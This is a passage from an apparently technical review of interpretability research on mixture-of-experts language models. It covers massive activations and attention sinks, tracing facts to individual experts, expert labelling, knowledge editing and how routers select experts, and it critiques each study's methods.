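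In another experiment that supports this account, Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced the massive activations in Llama 2 7B with their average over many texts instead of with zero. Average accuracy on five tests was 68.94 per cent, compared with 68.95 per cent for the intact model and 36.75 per cent with zeros. The model's accuracy therefore depended on those activations being large, but not on their carrying any information about the particular text.

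Nobody appears to have run this test on Expert 3, which also processes other tokens and may do something different with them. A researcher could skip the expert only on the tokens with massive activations, then only on all the others, and compare how much arithmetic accuracy drops. If skipping it on the tokens with massive activations caused nearly all the drop, the researcher could replace the expert's output on those tokens with a fixed vector. If accuracy then recovered, the expert's contribution to arithmetic would be to supply a constant.

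Other methods could also easily miss this role. Expert 3's most important outputs may occur on only a few tokens in a long text, so how often it is used would be a poor measure of its importance. Engmann and colleagues' test measures the loss only at the position where an expert is silent. If an expert's output on the first token changes how the model processes everything after it, the test would miss most of that expert's effect.

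Su and colleagues propose that super experts also help the model recognise where a text should end. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into simpler features, on a small dense model, Llama-3.2-1B. The features most closely associated with the model's outlying weights were strongly active at the marker for the end of a text. They suggest that this explains the endless repetition. The evidence is weaker than for the effect on attention, because it is a correlation in a model without experts, and a badly damaged model might repeat itself for many other reasons.

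### Why models have attention sinks

Sinks are usually explained by softmax, which makes a head's weights add up to 1. A head with nothing useful to add must still put its weight somewhere, and putting it on a token with a short value vector barely changes the head's output. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this explanation by training Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one part of the design or training at a time. The sink ratio in the table measures how common sinks are.

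| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| A gate that can turn each head down | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| No training on predictions from short contexts | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Extra normalisation shrank the massive activations but left the sinks in place, so a model can form sinks without values in the thousands. Adding a gate that depends on the current token's vector nearly eliminated both, and the model predicted text just as well. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks substitute for such a gate and let some heads concentrate on nearby text by ignoring the rest.

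A trained model can therefore depend on sinks even though a different design would not need them. Mixtral has no gate of this kind, and removing Expert 3 after training doesn't give it one. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues that sinks are necessary, with evidence from tasks where the model must respond to a trigger. The two positions are compatible if sinks are necessary only when attention has no gate or other way to add nothing.

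The last row of the table is harder to explain. Without training on short contexts, sinks became much rarer, yet the largest activation was ten times as large. If massive activations exist only to create sinks, they should have shrunk. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suggest that massive activations act as constants that the model can use anywhere, but it is unclear what a model with few sinks would use them for.

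Some newer mixture-of-experts models may have no equivalent of Expert 3. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that GPT-OSS and MiMo-V2-Flash have a learned bias in attention that absorbs unneeded weight, and that LongCat-Flash was trained with a penalty against sinks and massive activations. When Sun, Chen and colleagues earlier gave each attention head of a small GPT-2 model an extra learned key and value, the model developed no massive activations and predicted text as well as the standard one. Su and colleagues did not look for super experts in models with these changes.

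### How the expert acquired its role

Expert 3 has the same role in Mixtral's base and chat versions, so it must have acquired that role before chat training. Su and colleagues leave how super experts form during training to future work.

Expert 3 may have inherited its role in Mixtral from Mistral 7B, the dense model from which Mistral AI probably copied the experts' initial weights. Sun, Chen and colleagues noticed that both models have massive activations in dimension 2070 and suggested that Mixtral may have started from Mistral 7B. Mistral 7B's massive activations also first appear in the output of its second layer, the same layer where Expert 3 is found in Mixtral.

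*Sparse Upcycling* (2022), which introduced this way of building a mixture-of-experts model, describes how the copies diverge as the router sends them different tokens. All eight experts in the layer would initially have been able to produce the massive activations. If the router then kept sending the first token to Expert 3, further training would not have maintained this ability in the other experts, and they could have lost it.

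Mixtral's router selects two experts for every token, so a second expert must have processed the first token alongside Expert 3. The account above doesn't explain why no other expert's output comes close to 5,600. Perhaps one expert was enough and training weakened the other, or perhaps the router's second choice varied from text to text.

Copying also can't explain all super experts. Lo and colleagues note that DeepSeek trained its models from scratch, yet Su and colleagues found two super experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and ten in DeepSeek-R1. Some of the ten are shared experts, which run on every token, so a router's preference for the first token can't explain their role either.

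Researchers could test the inheritance account without training a model, because the weights of Mistral 7B and Mixtral are public. They would locate the outlying weights in the second layer of Mistral 7B and look for them in the same positions in Mixtral's eight experts. If the outlying weights remain in Expert 3 but are weaker in the other seven, Expert 3 probably inherited its role. If Expert 3's outlying weights are in unrelated positions, it probably developed the role during Mixtral's training.

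## Restoration and output analysis: what an expert adds to a prediction

Mixtral's Expert 3 affects almost every task, so its high score does little to explain any particular answer. Researchers can find the experts responsible for one answer by using restoration, which copies a component's output from an intact run into a corrupted one.

### Restoring a fact one expert at a time

Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, applied restoration to single experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral. Their prompts come from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts, each with a false alternative. One prompt is "Virginia State Route 33 is located in". The right next token is "Virginia", and the false alternative, or foil, is "Milan". The measure is the difference between their logits:

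$$\Delta = \ell(\text{true}) - \ell(\text{foil})$$

They ran each prompt twice, first unchanged and then with random noise added to the vectors of the subject's tokens (here "Virginia State Route 33"), so the model could no longer reliably identify the road. In Qwen3 the noise lowered the logit difference by about 5.7 on average. They then copied a whole layer's expert output from the clean run into the noised one, at the prompt's last token only. The resulting rise in the logit difference is the layer's rescue.

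The layer's output is a sum over experts, so the same can be done for one of them. If $c_e$ is expert $e$'s output times its routing weight, the patch is

$$\delta_e = c_e(\text{clean}) - c_e(\text{noised})$$

Adding this patch to the noised layer's output replaces what the expert added under noise with what it adds normally. Lu and colleagues kept the routing fixed, so no other expert took its place and no weights changed. An expert that was inactive in both runs has a patch of zero.

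Each model had 256 usable facts. Lu and colleagues used 128 of them, the discovery set, to choose a layer and then the expert with the highest average rescue among those that ran on at least half of the facts. They measured the results on the other 128, so an expert that did well by luck on the discovery set would have no advantage.

A high rescue could still be typical of the layer. They therefore calculated the chosen expert's specificity,

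$$\text{Spec} = R(e^*) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{r \in A} R(r)$$

where $R$ is an expert's rescue and $A$ is a set of other experts that the router selected in the same layer for the same clean prompt. There were three of these for Qwen3 and one for Mixtral.

### One expert in Qwen3 and a pair in Mixtral

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen layer | 44 | 19 |
| Rescue by the whole layer | 0.901 | 0.457 |
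| Chosen expert | 69 | 6 |
| Rescue by the expert | 0.463 | 0.099 |
| Specificity (95% interval) | 0.400 (0.276 to 0.533) | −0.175 (−0.284 to −0.072) |

In Qwen3, Expert 69 alone provides about half of the layer's rescue and does far better than the experts running beside it. The procedure picked Expert 69 every time across five splits of the facts and five thresholds. Patches taken from a different fact gave a rescue of −0.032, so what the expert adds depends on the particular fact. Part of its advantage comes from adding a longer vector. When Lu and colleagues compared it with an expert of similar routing weight and scaled both patches to the same length, Expert 69's lead fell from 0.459 to 0.188.

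The rescue of 0.463 is only about 8 per cent of the 5.7 lost to the noise. Expert 69 made the right token more probable on two thirds of the facts but never made it the model's first choice. The whole layer restores only about 16 per cent, so most of what the noise destroyed must depend on other layers or on earlier tokens.

The results by type of fact suggest that the expert might promote the names of places. Its rescue averaged more than 1 on facts about the country or administrative region something is in, a company's headquarters or a person's place of work, and was close to zero on facts about genres. But there were only five to twelve facts of each type, and the average for continents was 0.292, which fits this explanation poorly.

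Mixtral's Expert 6 seems unremarkable rather than harmful, despite its negative specificity. Restoring it helps slightly, and the figure is negative because restoring the router's other choice helps more. Much of the gap comes from facts on which the router did not select Expert 6. On the 83 facts where it ran in the clean run, its specificity was only −0.081, which implies an average of about −0.35 on the other 45.

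Restoring both of the experts that Mixtral's router selected in the clean run gives a rescue of 0.461. A substantial rescue is expected, because those two experts produce the layer's entire clean output. Lu and colleagues therefore compared the selected pair with eight random pairs and found that it beat their average by 0.303. This comparison favors the selected pair, because many experts in the random pairs were inactive in both runs and had nothing to restore. A stricter comparison uses only experts that were active in at least one of the two runs. On the 70 facts where this left other pairs to test, the selected pair beat the average alternative by 0.176. The selected pair therefore seems distinctive, but the experiment does not show that its two experts interact.

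Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's 128 small experts per layer may allow narrower roles than Mixtral's eight large ones, but the two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to establish that. They also state that their results do not identify where a model stores a fact, what would happen if the router could select experts again, or the complete circuit from subject to answer. Because they patched only the last token, they could not have detected an expert that recognises "Virginia State Route 33" while the model processes those words.

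### Projecting an output onto the vocabulary

Only three layers come after layer 44 in Qwen3, so a large part of Expert 69's effect may reach the logits directly. Researchers can calculate such direct effects from a single run, without corrupting anything.

The logit for a token is the dot product of the final residual stream with that token's vector $u_t$ in the model's last matrix. Since the residual stream is a sum, the dot product splits into one term for each component. Expert $i$'s term is its direct logit attribution for token $t$:

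$$A_{i \to t} = u_t \cdot N\bigl(g_i E_i(x)\bigr)$$

Here $N$ is a linear approximation to the rescaling that the model applies before its last matrix.

This example treats the toy layer from the background section as the model's last and ignores the rescaling. Expert A added (0.27, 0.81) and expert C added (0.07, −0.15). For a token with $u_t = (1, 1)$, A contributes 1.08 and C contributes −0.08. For a token with $u_t = (1, -1)$, they contribute −0.54 and 0.22. The same output raises one token's score and lowers another's, so an expert has a separate attribution for every token in the vocabulary.

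The method leaves out everything that later layers do with an expert's output. For example, Mixtral loses much of its accuracy without Expert 3, but the vector this expert adds to the first token never directly enters the last token's residual stream, so the vector's direct attribution for the answer is zero.

### Single neurons and the best of many experts

Herbst and colleagues used direct logit attribution to check descriptions of whole experts. Their case for describing whole experts begins with the neurons inside them. If each neuron responds to one thing, and the router sends the expert related tokens, the expert as a whole should have a describable job. (Whether the expert is the right unit at all is in dispute, as the next section explains.)

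They used sparse probing to test the neurons of six dense and six mixture-of-experts models for 58 concepts, including adjectives, superscripts in LaTeX (a language for typesetting mathematics), loops in code and words in capitals. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of it. They picked the $k$ neurons whose average activation differed most between examples and non-examples, with $k$ between 1 and 64, and trained a simple classifier on those neurons alone. If one neuron is enough to recognise superscripts, that neuron more or less stands for superscripts.

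One neuron was often nearly enough in the mixture-of-experts models, while dense models needed several. OLMoE did better than the dense OLMo-7B, which has about seven times as many active parameters. Mixtral beat its dense counterparts but did worse than models that run a smaller share of their experts, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B.

These scores come from the best expert in the best layer for each concept. The dense models in the study each have between 16 and 36 layers to choose from, while Mixtral has 256 experts, OLMoE 1,024 and Qwen3 6,144, so the sparser models also had more chances to produce a high score by luck. Each of their scores was also based on less data, because Herbst and colleagues probed an expert only on tokens that the router sent to it. An average Qwen3 expert would receive about 310 of the 5,000 tokens, which leaves fewer than 80 for testing.

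The filtering may also inflate the scores. These are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of the classifier's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of the true examples it finds). If 95 per cent of an expert's tokens are superscripts, a classifier that always answers "superscript" gets an F1 of 0.97 without using any neuron. Unless Herbst and colleagues rebalanced the tokens after filtering, the high scores are partly due to the router's selection of tokens.

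One defense of the comparison is that the search was meant to find each design's upper limit, and that the dense models also got their best layer. The paper also acknowledges that the router has already done some coarse sorting. The neuron counts are less lopsided than the expert counts, with about a million neurons to choose from in OLMoE and 350,000 in OLMo-7B. The difference between the designs may well be real, but its size is uncertain. Choosing each expert on one set of tokens and scoring it on another, with equal numbers of examples and non-examples, would give a fairer estimate.

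### Labelling experts and testing the labels

The labelling experiment avoids this problem because it covered every expert in 14 layers of OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Herbst and colleagues ran two million tokens of varied text through each model and found the 40 passages in which each expert added the longest vectors. They gave 20 of these passages to another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, along with the tokens that the expert's output promoted most, and Gemini wrote a label of a few words. Using only that label, Gemini then had to distinguish ten further passages for that expert from ten passages for other experts in the same layer.

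Most labels scored above 0.8, and Qwen3's often scored above 0.9. Several of the labels that failed were too narrow. Gemini described one OLMoE expert as predicting verbs of "achievement and overcoming" because a few passages contained words like "defeat". The expert also promoted ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call", so the label matched only one in ten of its passages.

A high score shows only that the label fits the expert where it acts most strongly. An average OLMoE expert processes about 250,000 of the two million tokens, but its label has to fit just 40 short passages. This may explain why the labels score so well even though Lasy and colleagues found that experts cover much more than a single subject. Herbst and colleagues do not claim that experts have only one function.

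To test whether labelled experts affect predictions, they took ten random experts from each of three OLMoE layers, had Gemini write 20 sentences for each expert from its label alone, and checked the sentences by hand. Each sentence has a trigger word, where the expert should run, and a target word that the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". They then ranked each expert among the 64 in its layer by its direct logit attribution for the target.

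In most cases the expert ranked first or in the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, it was inactive about 80 per cent of the time. Both results are weaker evidence than they seem. OLMoE runs only eight of its 64 experts on each token and the rest contribute nothing, so any active expert that raises the target's logit even slightly is in the top eight. A router that chose at random would leave a given expert out 87.5 per cent of the time. The labelled experts ran consistently on their own sentences, which is more convincing because it means the labels predict routing on new text. A first-place ranking is also informative, because the expert has to raise the logit more than the seven others running with it.

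Herbst and colleagues call this causal evidence, but they changed nothing inside the model. A projection shows what an expert's output would do to the logits if no later layer responded to it. In the last layer, this captures nearly all of the expert's effect. It is much less reliable in layer 4, one of the three they tested, because eleven more layers follow. Elsewhere in the study, they avoid projections from early layers because these are noisy. They could settle whether the effect is causal by switching off each expert at the trigger word and measuring the target's logit. They themselves advise treating labels as "tentative summaries" and checking them by ablation.

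### An expert that closes LaTeX brackets

Expert 17 in layer 15, OLMoE's last layer, is labeled "Closes LaTeX mathematical environments by predicting closing braces and formatting markers", and the label scored a perfect 1.0. The expert is most active on single letters inside formulas, such as the C in a bold matrix symbol, and it promotes closing braces. No layers follow it, so the projection should be close to its actual effect.

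Herbst and colleagues suggest that this expert tracks the structure of formulas, but its outputs are equally consistent with simpler explanations. An attention head may already have found the open brace and marked the token's vector, and the expert may only turn that mark into a higher logit for "}". Or the expert may have learned that a closing brace often follows a single letter in a formula, and ignore whether a brace is open. All of these explanations would lead to the same label and attributions. Testing formulas with unusual nesting, or with no brace to close, would distinguish some of them. To find out which neurons produce the expert's output and what they respond to, researchers have to analyse its weights.

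An engineer can still use a label like this to decide where to look when a model writes broken formulas, and by Cummins's standard the label describes a role in a larger capacity. But a label can get the role wrong even when its score is high. OLMoE's Expert 60 in layer 9 has the label "Proper names and locations from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African", with an F1 of 0.88. On closer inspection, Herbst and colleagues concluded that the expert responds to fragments of spelling such as "iy" and "aw", which are common in such names. The passages it responds to most strongly also include the name of a financial website, GuruFocus.

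They argue from the labels that experts specialise in small tasks rather than in subjects or individual tokens. To test this numerically, they sorted OLMoE's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the tokens each expert promotes depart from the layer's average. The bracket expert scored 0.049 with 10 clusters and 0.349 with 5,000. In late layers, the finest clusters gave by far the highest scores, which they take as evidence that experts specialise in tasks. But dividing a vocabulary more finely tends to raise such a score whatever the expert does, and the coarse clusters are not subjects. One of the ten, for example, consists of word stems. The scores support the claim that late experts promote narrow sets of tokens, but an expert in a narrow subject would also do this.

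### Which experts a fact depends on

An earlier study combined projection with removal. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, scored an expert by how much its output raises the log-probability of the right answer when they project the residual stream at that depth straight onto the vocabulary:

$$I_i = \log p\bigl(t \mid u + g_i E_i(u)\bigr) - \log p(t \mid u)$$

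Here $u$ is the residual stream just before the experts run. Like direct logit attribution, the score ignores later layers.

Li and colleagues propose that shared experts do basic work, such as recognising that Canada is a country, and that routed experts refine it into "Ottawa". Their main evidence comes from switching experts off in Qwen1.5-MoE. The right answer was among the model's top ten predictions for 3 per cent of prompts with only the shared experts, for none with only the top routed expert in each layer, and for 82 per cent with both, close to the usual 85. This is an example of the joint case from the theory section, and it shows that the model needs both kinds of expert. It doesn't show which kind recognises countries.

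They also blocked the experts they had ranked highest for each kind of fact and measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. For capital cities, blocking ten experts lowered this score from 0.71 to 0.40 in Qwen1.5-MoE and from 1.0 to 0.76 in OLMoE. The abstract gives OLMoE's loss as a "76% drop", but the table shows a drop of 24 per cent, so OLMoE lost less than Qwen1.5-MoE on capitals. It lost more on countries' languages, falling from 0.96 to 0.68 while Qwen1.5-MoE barely changed.

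In another intervention, Li and colleagues suppressed one attention head in Qwen1.5-MoE. This roughly halved the routing probabilities of the top four experts and lowered the mean reciprocal rank by 29 per cent. Forcing one expert in layer 20 to run restored the mean reciprocal rank to 85 per cent of its original value. The head therefore affects the answer partly by influencing which experts run. Li and colleagues also compare designs, and report that mixture-of-experts models gain 31 per cent more per layer than dense ones (37 per cent in another version of the paper). This comparison is less informative because dividing by the number of layers favours shallow models. Mixtral and the dense Mistral 7B, which both have 32 layers, score almost the same (0.212 and 0.211).

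A newer method finds experts for individual facts by comparing a model's correct and incorrect answers to the same question in different languages. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, asked GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B obscure questions in up to 42 languages. The models usually answered correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. For each question, Bandarkar and colleagues looked for experts with higher routing weights when the answer was right, excluding the first and last layers and any expert that ranked highly for many questions. They then disabled the experts they found, about 20 out of some 6,000, and asked the question again.

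| Experts barred | GLM-4.5-Air: right answers lost | Qwen3-30B-A3B: right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Those found for this question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Those found for another question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Random experts, same number | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The middle row makes this strong evidence of specificity, because the damage there would have been similar if these experts mattered for factual questions in general. Bandarkar and colleagues do not claim that the experts store the fact, since the experts might support some other step in retrieving it. Some of the experts may also simply process the words of the correct answer, because the routing weights were averaged over the whole exchange, including the model's reply. Repeating the analysis with routing from the question alone would test this.

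Raising the router's scores for the same experts did not improve the models' answers in the languages where they had failed. Bandarkar and colleagues think the experts lacked information that earlier layers should have supplied. The method also works only for facts that a model knows unreliably. Barring the experts did much less damage when the model had been right in more than 80 per cent of languages, perhaps because it can retrieve well-known facts in several ways.

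### Finding a fact and editing it

Many researchers look for the components behind a fact because they want to change the fact. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues published ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by editing one feed-forward layer of a dense model. They used restoration results to choose the layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether restoration results predict where such edits work.

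They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a dense model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. For each fact, they measured the effect of restoring each layer and the success of editing it. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between restoration effect and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success on its own, and adding the restoration results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

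ROME's average scores were above 96 per cent in every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, which left little variation for restoration to explain. But the result also held for other editing methods and for other goals, such as erasing a fact. In those cases the choice of layer explained less of the variation, and restoration still added at most 3.2 percentage points. They conclude that restoration shows where a model carries information about a fact, not where an edit will change the answer.

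Later work also gave reason to doubt that a successful edit shows that a behaviour is located where the edit was made. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a dense model with 1,024 attention heads. An established method had picked out the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Simple edits to these heads made the model more truthful, while the same kind of edit to random heads mostly did not. This difference disappeared when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit for each set. The random heads then did as well as the chosen ones, and both did about as well as training across all the heads. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five were each enough to achieve this result.

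For experts, a short calculation shows why a successful edit is such weak evidence. An expert's output is $W_n k_n$, where $k_n$ holds the values of its neurons and $W_n$ is its last matrix. Suppose an editor wants to add a vector $r$ to the layer's output on one prompt. Changing the matrix by

$$\Delta_n = \frac{r\,k_n^{\top}}{g_n \lVert k_n \rVert^2}$$

does it exactly, because $g_n \Delta_n k_n = r$. This works for any expert that runs on the prompt and has at least one active neuron, whether or not it had anything to do with the fact.

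The experts would differ in their side effects, since the edit also changes the output for every other input that activates the same neurons. In a mixture-of-experts model, these changes can also alter the routing in later layers. Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) limit these side effects in *MoEEdit* by allowing only edits that leave each expert's output unchanged on a set of protected prompts. They report better results than editors designed for dense models, but did not set out to test whether restoration identifies the best experts to edit. Lu and colleagues' result suggests testing this by writing the same new facts into Expert 69 and into the other experts that run beside it in layer 44, then comparing how many unrelated facts change.

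## Studies of the router: why an expert is chosen

Expert 69 in Qwen3 can contribute to a fact only at tokens where the router selects it. Researchers can describe this selection more exactly than any other part of the mechanism because the router is linear. It only computes weighted sums of its input, while an expert's neurons also multiply such sums together. Yoon and colleagues note that a single linear map is the standard router in recent open-weight models.

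Anyone with the model's weights can calculate why an expert scored higher than the others for a given token. It is harder to find out what the directions in the router's input vector represent and how earlier layers produced them.

### Similar vectors get similar scores

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick build their argument in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* on this linearity. For two tokens with vectors $x$ and $x'$,

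$$\lVert W_r x - W_r x' \rVert \le \lVert W_r \rVert \, \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

where $\lVert W_r \rVert$ is the largest factor by which the router's matrix can stretch a vector. If the two vectors are close, the two sets of scores must be close too. (They sharpen the bound by measuring distance only along the directions in which the model's vectors vary most.) On web text in five models, tokens with close vectors did have close scores. They conclude that specialisation comes from how a model arranges its vectors, not from the router itself.

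The router can select different experts for two vectors even when their scores are close. In the toy layer from the background section, the vectors (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01) are almost identical, but the router selects experts C and A for the first and C and B for the second, because A and B are nearly tied.

Vectors can also have similar scores without being similar. Suppose the toy vectors had a third number, which every router row multiplied by zero. Then (2, 1, 50) and (2, 1, −50) would be far apart but have the same scores. The paper's abstract calls similar vectors "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar use of experts. But "necessary" is too strong, because the paper's measurements include many distant pairs with similar scores.

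The penalty for uneven use also shapes what the router responds to. If all tokens' vectors share a large component, that component pushes every token towards the same experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove, for a simplified penalty, that a router can come close to minimising it only if the shared component adds nearly the same amount to every expert's score. Adding the same number to every score changes neither the selection nor the routing weights. They found signs of this in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 32 experts per layer. Its tokens' vectors become more alike with depth, but from about the middle of the model onwards, the routers' scores do not.

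If routing follows the geometry of the vectors, it need not match any human category. One study tested this using solutions that 60 reasoning models had written to 30 questions from a mathematics competition. It recorded which experts each solution activated in three mixture-of-experts models, and kept the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80 per cent of the solution's routing. It measured the overlap between two sets as the number of experts in both divided by the number in at least one. Different models' solutions to the same question overlapped by about 60 per cent, which was close to the overlap between one model's solutions to different questions. One model's repeated solutions to the same question overlapped considerably more.

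This is weaker evidence against interpretable experts than it seems. Two random sets that each contained 80 per cent of the experts would overlap by 67 per cent, and smaller random sets would overlap less, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the sets. All the solutions are also in mathematics, so the comparison can't show whether routing differs between subjects. It does show that who writes a solution affects routing about as much as the question does, which we would expect if routing depends heavily on wording and layout.

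Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also found that recording routing only on prompts can mislead, because experts that seem dispensable on prompts may be needed for generating answers. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts. The researchers then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, chosen by their use on a single hand-written paragraph. The loss on various prompts rose by less than 10 per cent, but the loss on generated answers rose substantially. ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, a model without step-by-step reasoning, showed no comparable collapse in routing, and the researchers suspect that the cause is the fixed way gpt-oss begins its answers.

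### The part of the vector that affects selection

The third number in the toy example has no effect on selection, and real vectors have many such directions. Qwen3-30B-A3B's vectors have 2,048 dimensions and each of its routers has 128 rows, so at least 1,920 independent directions leave the scores unchanged. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, use this fact to split each vector into two perpendicular parts:

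$$x = x_{vis} + x_{blind}, \qquad W_r\,x_{blind} = 0$$

The router-visible part of $x$ is its projection onto the span of the router's rows, and the router-blind part is the remainder. The split requires no training because the router's weights alone determine it.

The blind part is guaranteed to add nothing to any expert's score. It can still affect the routing weights, because the model divides the vector by its root mean square before routing, and the blind part counts towards that value. A longer blind part shrinks all the scores by the same factor. In a router without biases, this keeps their order but makes the weights more equal. The visible part usually includes one direction that raises all scores equally and so has no effect on which experts are chosen.

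Ye and colleagues trained probes (simple classifiers) to predict the router's top choice from each part of the vector. The table gives the probes' approximate accuracies across six models.

| Part of the vector | Top expert in this layer | Top expert in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Router-visible | 99% | 35% |
| Router-blind | 67% | 65% |

The visible part fixes the scores, so the probe's 99 per cent accuracy on it confirms that the split works. The blind part contributes nothing to the current scores, yet a probe can predict the top expert from it 67 per cent of the time, because the two parts contain related information. A feature that predicts an expert's selection may therefore play no role in causing it.

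From the right-hand column, Ye and colleagues infer that the visible part controls the current layer, while experts transform the blind part into the next layer's control signal. Geometry alone might produce much of this pattern. If the next router's rows pointed in random directions, about 94 per cent of their squared length in Qwen3 would fall within the current blind part. A probe also has fifteen times as many dimensions to use in the blind part as in the visible part. In addition, the probe predicts the next layer's choice from the vector before the current experts run, so much of that choice may not depend on them.

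The same doubt applies to the finding that a token's language, identity and position are mostly in the blind part, especially in the middle layers. A random 128-dimensional slice of the vector would also contain less of this information than the remaining 1,920 dimensions. Comparing the visible part with such slices would show whether it contains less of this information than its size alone would explain.

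Some evidence suggests that routing depends on surface properties in at least some layers. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a decoder to reconstruct 32-token passages using only the experts selected for each token. The decoder recovered 91.2 per cent of the tokens, and a simpler network recovered 63.1 per cent. This could still be consistent with Ye and colleagues' account, because they found that surface properties affect routing in the earliest and final layers. A decoder can also use the predictability of ordinary text to fill gaps. Training the decoder on selections from only the middle layers would test Ye and colleagues' claim more directly.

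### Tracing a score to earlier layers

Like a logit, a router score splits into one term, or sub-score, for each earlier component. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, write the score of expert $i$ as

$$s_i = \sum_c w_i \cdot \frac{\gamma \odot z_c}{\mathrm{RMS}(u)}$$

Here $w_i$ is the expert's router row, $z_c$ is the vector that component $c$ added, and $u$ is the residual stream before rescaling. $\mathrm{RMS}(u)$ is the root mean square of $u$, and $\gamma$ holds the learned scale of each dimension. The components are the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier attention and expert layers. These layer outputs split further into the outputs of single attention heads and experts.

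The sub-scores add up exactly to the score at a given token. They don't predict what the score would be without a component, because removing it would also change the root mean square and the outputs of later components.

Li, Zhang and colleagues measure a component's influence on a layer by the variance of its sub-scores across that layer's experts. A component that adds 5 to every expert's score has zero variance and does not affect which experts the router selects.

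They applied this to OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral, using passages cut to 32 tokens. In OLMoE, the original token vector mattered most in the first two layers, and its influence then fell quickly. Attention had more influence than earlier experts in the first four layers, but after that the earlier experts usually had more. This fits what Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick observed about the word "apple" in gpt-oss-20b. In the first layer, the router selected largely the same experts for it in everyday text and in text about programming, but the overlap shrank in later layers.

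Attention heads with a known function can influence routing too. Li, Zhang and colleagues used unfinished sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just as John is giving something to someone, so the correct next word is "Mary". In OLMoE, the heads that carry the right name to the end of the sentence also had a relatively strong influence on routing in the last layer, so the router's choice there depends partly on the answer those heads have already supplied.

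Expert 9 in layer 1 and Expert 14 in layer 4 of OLMoE had an unusually lasting influence on routing in later layers. Li, Zhang and colleagues set the sub-scores from each layer-1 expert to zero in turn and ranked the experts in layers 5, 10 and 15 again. Removing Expert 9's sub-scores changed the ranks of the selected experts far more than removing any other expert's. Across the 64 experts, the variance of the sub-scores had rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.71 with these changes, so variance is a reasonable guide to influence but not a substitute for the intervention.

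They then set the experts' whole outputs to zero. Removing Expert 9 also eliminated the influence of Expert 14's layer, and removing Expert 14 left only a faint trace of Expert 9's influence. Removing a third expert for comparison had no such effect. They conclude that Expert 9 activates Expert 14 and that the two must act together, much like the joint pair in the theory section. Part of any contribution score for Expert 9 would therefore come from the experts that it causes later routers to select. These measurements concern only routing, so they don't show how much the pair matters for the model's predictions.

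Mixtral's Expert 3, the most important expert in the Shapley study, has the least influence on the next layer's routing of the eight experts in its layer, yet its influence on routing is high in layers 28 to 31. These averages exclude the first token, where its best-known effect occurs.

The late influence might be partly an artefact. In dense models, one or a few layers near the end cancel the massive activations. If this also happens in Mixtral, the root mean square falls sharply at the affected tokens, while the formula still includes Expert 3's original output at full size. Expert 3's sub-scores would then grow, and the cancelling layer would have large sub-scores of the opposite sign. Adding the two sets before taking the variance would show how much influence is left.

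### The features behind a selection

Sub-scores identify the component that raised an expert's score, but not the property of the text that it responded to. Lasy and colleagues looked for such properties by breaking each vector down into features with sparse autoencoders. They began with an expert's routing margin,

$$m_i = s_i - \tau_i$$

where $\tau_i$ is the $k$-th highest score among the other experts. The router selects expert $i$ when the margin is positive. If a feature has strength $z_f$ and direction $d_f$, removing it lowers the margin by about

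$$c_{if} = z_f\, d_f \cdot \nabla m_i$$

where the gradient $\nabla m_i$ is the direction in which the margin rises fastest. In the simplest case, this is the expert's router row minus the row of the expert at the threshold. Lasy and colleagues ranked features by how much more they add to the margin when the router selects the expert than when it doesn't.

A router row is a single direction, but many unrelated features can point partly along it, and any one of them may be enough to get the expert selected. For example, the features of expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b include words for bruises and other injuries, punctuation in code and formulas, the last fragments of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes.

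Lasy and colleagues call this superposed specialisation and offer two reasons for it. Features that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering. The penalty for uneven use may also spread a subject across experts, because a small training batch covers few subjects but must still use every expert.

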